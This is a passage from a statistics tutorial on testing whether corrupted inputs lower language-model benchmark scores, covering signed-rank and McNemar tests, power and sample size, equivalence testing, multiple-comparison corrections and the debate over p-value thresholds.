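Even when pairs are independent, a p-value depends heavily on how many there are. The signed-rank test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold with only a handful of pairs, however large the corruption's effect, but with tens of thousands it can detect drops that no user would notice.

### The smallest possible p-value

The exact signed-rank test gives its lowest two-sided p-value, 2/2ⁿ, when all n non-zero differences have the same sign. It therefore needs at least six pairs to reach 0.05. The normal approximation would give 0.043 for five pairs whose differences all have the same sign.

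A study that runs several tests needs more pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive among them at or below 5%. With 15 tests the threshold is 0.05/15, or 0.0033, which can be reached only with ten or more pairs.

| Pairs with a non-zero difference | Smallest two-sided p-value | Most tests that Bonferroni allows |
|---|---|---|
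| 5 | 0.0625 | None |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |
| 12 | 0.0005 | 102 |

A single tie can change whether a result remains significant after correction for repeated testing. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) compares text-compression algorithms on ten sets of strings. One algorithm, T-NDR, beat two rivals on all ten sets, for a p-value of 0.0020. It beat two others on nine sets and tied on the tenth, for a p-value of 0.0039. After a Bonferroni correction for 15 tests, only the results with a p-value of 0.0020 would remain significant.

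Very small samples also have little power. With six pairs, five drops and one gain give a p-value of at least 0.0625, however small the gain. If a corruption has a 90% chance of lowering each score, all six scores will drop only 53% of the time.

### Normal intervals on small benchmarks

Small benchmarks also cause problems for confidence intervals. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against the usual interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT), 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. Many specialised benchmarks are this small. MLE-bench, for example, has 75 machine learning competitions.

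Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmark results with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval did so 92.5% of the time, averaged over true accuracies from 0 to 100%. The interval does much worse near the ends of that range. It contains the true accuracy 94.3% of the time when that accuracy is 50%, but only about 87% of the time when it is 98%. This is mainly because the model gets every question right in 13% of samples, which gives a zero-width interval at 100% that misses the true accuracy.

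If a mild corruption changes none of the results on 20 questions, the normal interval for the drop in accuracy runs from 0 to 0. This interval is too narrow, because a corruption that spoiled 10% of answers would still leave all 20 unchanged 12% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals for comparing two models that answer the same questions. In small samples, all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried, including the bootstrap, were too narrow. They recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. Their main simulations drew the true accuracies from that same distribution, which favours the Bayesian method, but it generally did no worse than the normal interval with other distributions. The exact version of McNemar's test remains a safe choice for the p-value.

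### Significant drops that hardly matter

A small drop on a large benchmark can have a lower p-value than a larger drop on a small benchmark. In the results of Kostić and colleagues, replacing words with synonyms lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MMLU by 0.9 percentage points (p < 0.001) and Qwen3-235B's exact-match score on SQuAD by 2.1 points, which was not significant. The MMLU test had 15,858 questions, by the paper's count, and the SQuAD test had 1,000. This difference in sample size could fully explain why only the smaller drop was significant. If 11.7% of outcomes switched in both cases, McNemar's z would be 3.3 for the smaller drop and 1.9 for the larger one.

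The statistically significant drop is the less important of the two, because Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 25.7% on the clean questions, about the same as guessing.

Equal drops on the same questions can also differ in significance. After the syntactic changes, Mistral-Small and GPT-OSS-20b both had a net loss of 19 exact matches out of 1,000 on SQuAD, but the loss was significant only for Mistral-Small. This can happen because more of GPT-OSS-20b's outcomes switched between matching and not matching. A net loss of 19 is significant only if fewer than about 94 outcomes switched in total.

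In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that explain product recommendations. They corrupted each user's shopping history, for example by adding accidental clicks, and measured how similar the new explanation was to the original on a scale from 0 to 1. The average similarity fell by 1.7%, from 0.533 at the mildest of five corruption levels to 0.524 at the most severe. They report a p-value below 0.05 and a Cohen's d of 0.18, and rightly describe the effect as small.

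The p-value may be too low, because the same 20 users supply the explanations at every corruption level. The 0.533 at the mildest level is more interesting than the decline, because the explanations are already very different there. Corruption may account for only part of that difference, since Zhang and colleagues do not report how similar two explanations of the same clean history would be.

This problem will grow as evaluations get larger. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes software for testing models on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, and recommends reporting effect sizes because such large datasets can reveal differences with no practical importance. If 10% of a million examples switch outcome, a drop of about 0.06 percentage points is significant at the 0.05 level.

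### How many pairs a study needs

The required sample size depends on the size of the effect a researcher wants to detect. For the signed-rank test, the relevant effect is the Walsh share p, the chance that two randomly chosen differences have a positive sum. With n pairs, z averages about √(3n) × (p − ½) across samples, with a standard deviation of about 1.

The test rejects at the 0.05 level when z is more than 1.96 from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the average z must be another 0.84 from zero, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting the average z to 1.96 + 0.84 and solving for n gives a formula that Gottfried Noether published in 1987:

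n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/[3(p − ½)²]

| Walsh share | Average shift, in standard deviations of d (if normal) | Pairs for 80% power | Pairs for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 or 0.45 | 0.09 | 1,047 | 1,401 |
| 0.60 or 0.40 | 0.18 | 262 | 351 |
| 0.70 or 0.30 | 0.37 | 66 | 88 |

Halving the distance from ½ quadruples the required sample size. The formula assumes that every score changes. If only 10% of items change and the test drops the zeros, about 2,620 items are needed to get 262 usable pairs.

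Shieh, Jan and Randles (2007), in *Power and sample size determinations for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, checked the formula by simulation. It works well for small effects but is conservative for large ones, giving more pairs than necessary, because it assumes that the rank sum varies as much as it would under the null hypothesis. For a normal distribution shifted by one standard deviation, the formula gives 12 pairs for a one-sided test with 80% power, while a more exact calculation gives nine. Nine pairs gave 85% power in the simulations.

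A planner still needs a value for p. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Formulae for power analyses for one-sample t and sign tests* estimates it from an earlier study by subtracting the number of gains from W+ and dividing by n(n − 1)/2. The subtraction removes the Walsh averages that pair a difference with itself. In its example, seven of ten differences are gains and W+ is 44, so p is 37/45, or 0.82, and the next study would need 26 pairs. But ten differences give only a rough estimate, and if the true value were 0.64, the study would need 134 pairs. Choosing p from the smallest effect that would matter is usually better.

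For right-or-wrong scores, the same reasoning applied to McNemar's test gives approximately

N = 7.85 × f/δ²

where f is the share of outcomes that switch and δ is the drop in accuracy. If 10% of outcomes switch, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 1,960 questions and detecting a 1-point drop takes about 7,850.

### Why power at the observed effect is no verdict

Kotawala (2026) applied this calculation to public leaderboards in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many questions would give 80% power to detect a gap as large as the observed one, and called the comparison unresolved if the benchmark had fewer. Of 40 comparisons among five small models on four benchmarks, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. No comparison with a gap above 5 points was unresolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro,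 which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours were unresolved.

The second count rose to 6 of 9 when Kotawala allowed for correlation within the benchmark's 14 subjects. The models in fourth and fifth place differ by 6.6 points, which would normally take only 432 questions to detect. The correction raises that to 13,621 because particular subjects account for much of the gap. The higher figure matters for claims about new subjects, but a 6.6-point gap on 12,032 questions is very strong evidence of a difference on MMLU-Pro's own mix of subjects.

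One pair of models differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag, a benchmark of 10,042 questions about how a passage continues. McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, and its exact version gave 0.054. By Kotawala's calculation, the benchmark had only about half the questions it needed.

The ratio of actual to required questions is z²/7.85, so on any benchmark, a comparison with a p-value of 0.05 has 1.96²/7.85, or about 49%, of the questions it needs. A comparison counts as resolved only if z is at least 2.80, which means a p-value of about 0.005 or less. Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio adds no information to the p-value for a single pair.

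Power computed at the observed effect is circular in the same way. A result with a p-value of 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and one with a p-value of 0.30 about 18%. Blaming a non-significant result on low observed power therefore only repeats that the result was not significant. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey made this criticism in 2001, and Kotawala cites it as a reason not to use the ratio to decide whether a ranking is true. Power is informative when the effect comes from outside the data, such as a 2-point drop that would change a decision.

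Kotawala also found a mistake that is easy to make when planning paired studies. If two accuracies are 65% and 60% and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the correct sample size is 1,028 questions. Three widely used formulas and programs give 736 per group for unpaired data, and a user who multiplies this by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gets only 515. This shortcut fails because the variance of a difference includes the variances of both scores.

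### When a p-value becomes a score

The DHP benchmark uses p-values to grade language models as judges of text. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *DHP Benchmark*, had each judge rate 100 original texts and the same texts after corruptions such as typos or invented names. They used a one-sided signed-rank test to check whether the ratings fell, and converted the p-value into a "discernment score":

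D = log(p-value)/log(0.05)

A p-value of 0.05 gives a score of 1, and 0.0025 gives a score of 2. Wang and colleagues interpret a score below 1 as a failure to detect the damage.

The score depends on the number of texts as well as the judge. Suppose a judge tends to prefer the originals, with a Walsh share of 0.65 in their favour. The typical results would be:

| Texts | z | One-sided p-value | Discernment score |
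|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.30 | 0.097 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.60 | 0.0047 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 5.20 | 0.0000001 | 5.4 |

The same judge fails with 25 texts and passes easily with 400. Every DHP dataset has 100 texts, so it is reasonable to compare judges on one dataset, but not to compare their scores with those from a larger or smaller study. Like the signed-rank test, the score does not measure how many points the ratings fall.

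As printed, the unweighted formula for combining criteria such as fluency and coherence divides 1 by the sum of the reciprocal p-values, whereas a harmonic mean would divide the number of criteria by that sum. With the printed formula, four p-values of 0.20 would combine to 0.05 and give a passing score of 1, although none of them is significant. The version with expert weights avoids this problem because its weights sum to 1. The paired probability of superiority and the average fall in rating, each with a confidence interval, would describe a judge's ability much better.

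### Testing whether a corruption is harmless

A non-significant drop is often weak evidence of robustness. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls a small and a large model "tied" because a signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.83, but a high p-value can also come from noisy data. Qwen3-235B's drop of 2.1 points on SQuAD was not significant, which means that at least about 115 of the 1,000 outcomes must have switched. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about zero to a drop of 4.2 points, or is even wider, so the result doesn't rule out a drop twice as large as the one observed.

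To show that a corruption is harmless, a researcher has to reverse the null hypothesis. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the change is large enough to matter and looks for evidence against this. The standard method is called TOST, for "two one-sided tests":

1. Before seeing the data, choose a margin, which is the smallest change that would matter. Here it is 2 percentage points.
2. Test whether the true change is above −2 points, with a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.
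3. Test whether it is below +2 points in the same way.
4. Conclude that the conditions are equivalent only if both tests reject.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail. For right-or-wrong scores with b losses and c gains among N questions, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

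√[b + c − (b − c)²/N]/N

Two invented studies illustrate the method:

| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 10,000 |
| Right to wrong | 24 | 560 |
| Wrong to right | 18 | 480 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| McNemar's p-value | 0.35 | 0.013 |
| Standard error (points) | 1.62 | 0.32 |
| 90% confidence interval | −4.2 to +1.2 | −1.3 to −0.3 |
| Equivalent within 2 points | Not shown | Yes |

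An ordinary significance test would make the model in study A look robust and the one in study B look fragile. The equivalence test supports the opposite reading, because study B rules out a 2-point drop and study A does not. If only a drop matters, the researcher can skip step 3, which makes this a non-inferiority test.

Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If 10% of outcomes switch and the true change is zero, reaching 80% power takes about 2,140 questions for a 2-point margin and about 8,560 for a 1-point margin.

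Results like study B's occur in practice. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of English and Korean puzzles, found significant differences between the two languages for 4 of 12 models. The differences were at most 4.8 points, and all 12 models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. That margin would be too wide for most robustness studies, since more than half of the 23 models in the synonym test on MMLU would probably pass too.

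*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) tests for equivalence only when the signed-rank test finds no significant difference. This rule would miss every case where a difference is significant but too small to matter. It is better to run both tests whatever the signed-rank result.

The choice of equivalence margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares versions of a language model by their loss, a measure of prediction error. With a margin of 0.02, 5 of the 10 pairs were equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 were. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) handles this well. It set its margin in advance, choosing 5 points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

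If nobody chose an equivalence margin in advance, the data can still rule out large effects. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each result would have passed, and calls it an exclusion bound rather than a demonstration of equivalence. For one replication the bound was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

Researchers should also save each item's outcome with a label that links it across the two conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had 5,000 items per condition but did not link them across conditions, so its equivalence test for one key comparison used only three averages, one per run. The paper acknowledges that a paired test on the items would have been stronger.

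### Many corruptions, severities and models

A robustness study can easily produce a hundred tests. *RobustExplain* has five corruptions, five severities and four models, which makes 100 combinations. If none of the corruptions had an effect and the tests were independent, about five would still be significant at the 0.05 level, and the chance of at least one significant result would be 99.4%.

Few studies correct for multiple tests. *Why Most Published Findings at SIGIR Are (Probably) False*, a blog post about a 2025 conference on search engines, examined a sample of 64 papers. Of the 25 that used significance tests, only 8% made this correction.

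Kostić and colleagues mention no correction for their 138 McNemar tests (23 models, three benchmarks and two corruptions). This hardly matters for synonyms on MMLU, where 22 of 23 drops have p-values below 0.001. It matters more for the syntactic changes on AMEGA, where only five models have significant drops and none of the p-values is below 0.001. Correcting for 23 tests would require a p-value below about 0.002, so possibly none of the five drops would remain significant.

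The Holm correction gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its rank times 0.05/m, and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. In this invented example, a researcher tests six corruptions:

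| Corruption | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Typos | 0.008 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Added context | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| Word order | 0.024 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Split words | 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Capital letters | 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, five results are significant. Bonferroni leaves two, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg four.

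Holm is the better choice when a single false alarm would be harmful, for example when a paper names particular models as fragile. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for weaknesses that someone will check later. It limits the average share of false discoveries among significant results over many repetitions of the study. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) overstates this guarantee by describing it as a limit on the expected number of false discoveries among the k results that a study declares significant. If no corruption had any effect, every significant result would be false, and the method would only ensure that at most 5% of studies had any such results. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

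A study's main finding can still hold after correction for repeated testing. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) tested whether language models flag an error more often when its source has a different label. Of 48 paired comparisons, 28 remained significant after the Holm correction. The number of model and task combinations with at least one significant result fell from 10 of 12 to 9 of 12.

Corrections reduce power. For 40 tests, Kotawala calculates that Bonferroni multiplies the required sample by 2.11. A researcher can limit this increase by naming one main test in advance, such as the average drop over all corruptions, and treating the rest as exploratory. The researcher also has to fix the family of tests in advance. Ten models allow 9 comparisons between neighbours or 45 between all pairs, and a researcher who chose after seeing the p-values could pick whichever set gave the more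 convenient result.

Testing the same comparison repeatedly as data arrive also raises the Type I error rate. If a researcher checks after each of five equal batches of questions and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the rate is about 14%. Leaderboards that keep adding results always have this problem. Kotawala's remedy is a test that stays valid whenever the researcher stops, but it roughly doubles the sample required on MMLU-Pro.

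### Choosing the corruption after seeing the results

Researchers may run more tests than they report. Suppose a researcher tries 20 corruptions on separate sets of 1,000 questions and reports only the most damaging. If none has a real effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one p-value is below 0.05. Selecting the worst result also biases the estimated effect. If 10% of outcomes switch by chance, each estimated change has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and the largest of the 20 estimated drops will typically be about 1.9 points.

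A researcher might also choose a severity level, scoring rule or subset of models after seeing which gives the clearest result. This can be harder to notice than choosing from a list of corruptions.

Searching for the worst corruption is reasonable when the aim is to learn how badly a system can fail, but the size of the drop must then be measured on new data. The researcher can choose the corruption using half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half, with no correction needed if there is only one final test. Otherwise, the paper should report and correct for all 20 corruptions.

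### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Statisticians disagree about whether a fixed threshold such as 0.05 should have any special status. In a 2016 statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association warned that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, and that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It did not recommend abandoning p-values.

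In 2017 Daniel Benjamin and 71 co-authors proposed lowering the usual threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005, and calling results between the two "suggestive". They argued that a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence. Under one common bound, data with a p-value of exactly 0.05 are at most about 2.5 times as likely under a real effect as under no effect. For a p-value of 0.005, the limit is about 14 times. Keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold would take about 70% more data.

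Daniël Lakens and a similarly large group replied that no single threshold suits every study, and that researchers should choose and justify their own before collecting data. Blakeley McShane and colleagues proposed dropping thresholds altogether and treating the p-value as one piece of evidence among several. Defenders of thresholds answer that a rule set in advance makes it harder for researchers to explain away unwelcome results.

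In the HellaSwag comparison, two standard tests of the same data gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.054, which is a good reason not to take the 0.05 threshold too literally. Tests could disagree in the same way around a threshold of 0.005. The stricter threshold would also do little to exclude trivial effects on large benchmarks, where a drop of 0.9 points already has a p-value below 0.001. In robustness research, it is rarely plausible that a corruption has exactly no effect, so the size of the drop usually matters more than the strength of the evidence that it is not zero.

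Thresholds are most useful when the developer has to make a decision based directly on the test, such as whether to release an updated model. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. If a missed drop in performance could harm patients and a false alarm would lead only to an afternoon of further testing, a threshold of 0.10 or 0.20 may be more sensible than 0.05. A non-inferiority test suits this decision even better, because it requires the developer to show that any drop is smaller than a chosen margin before releasing the model.
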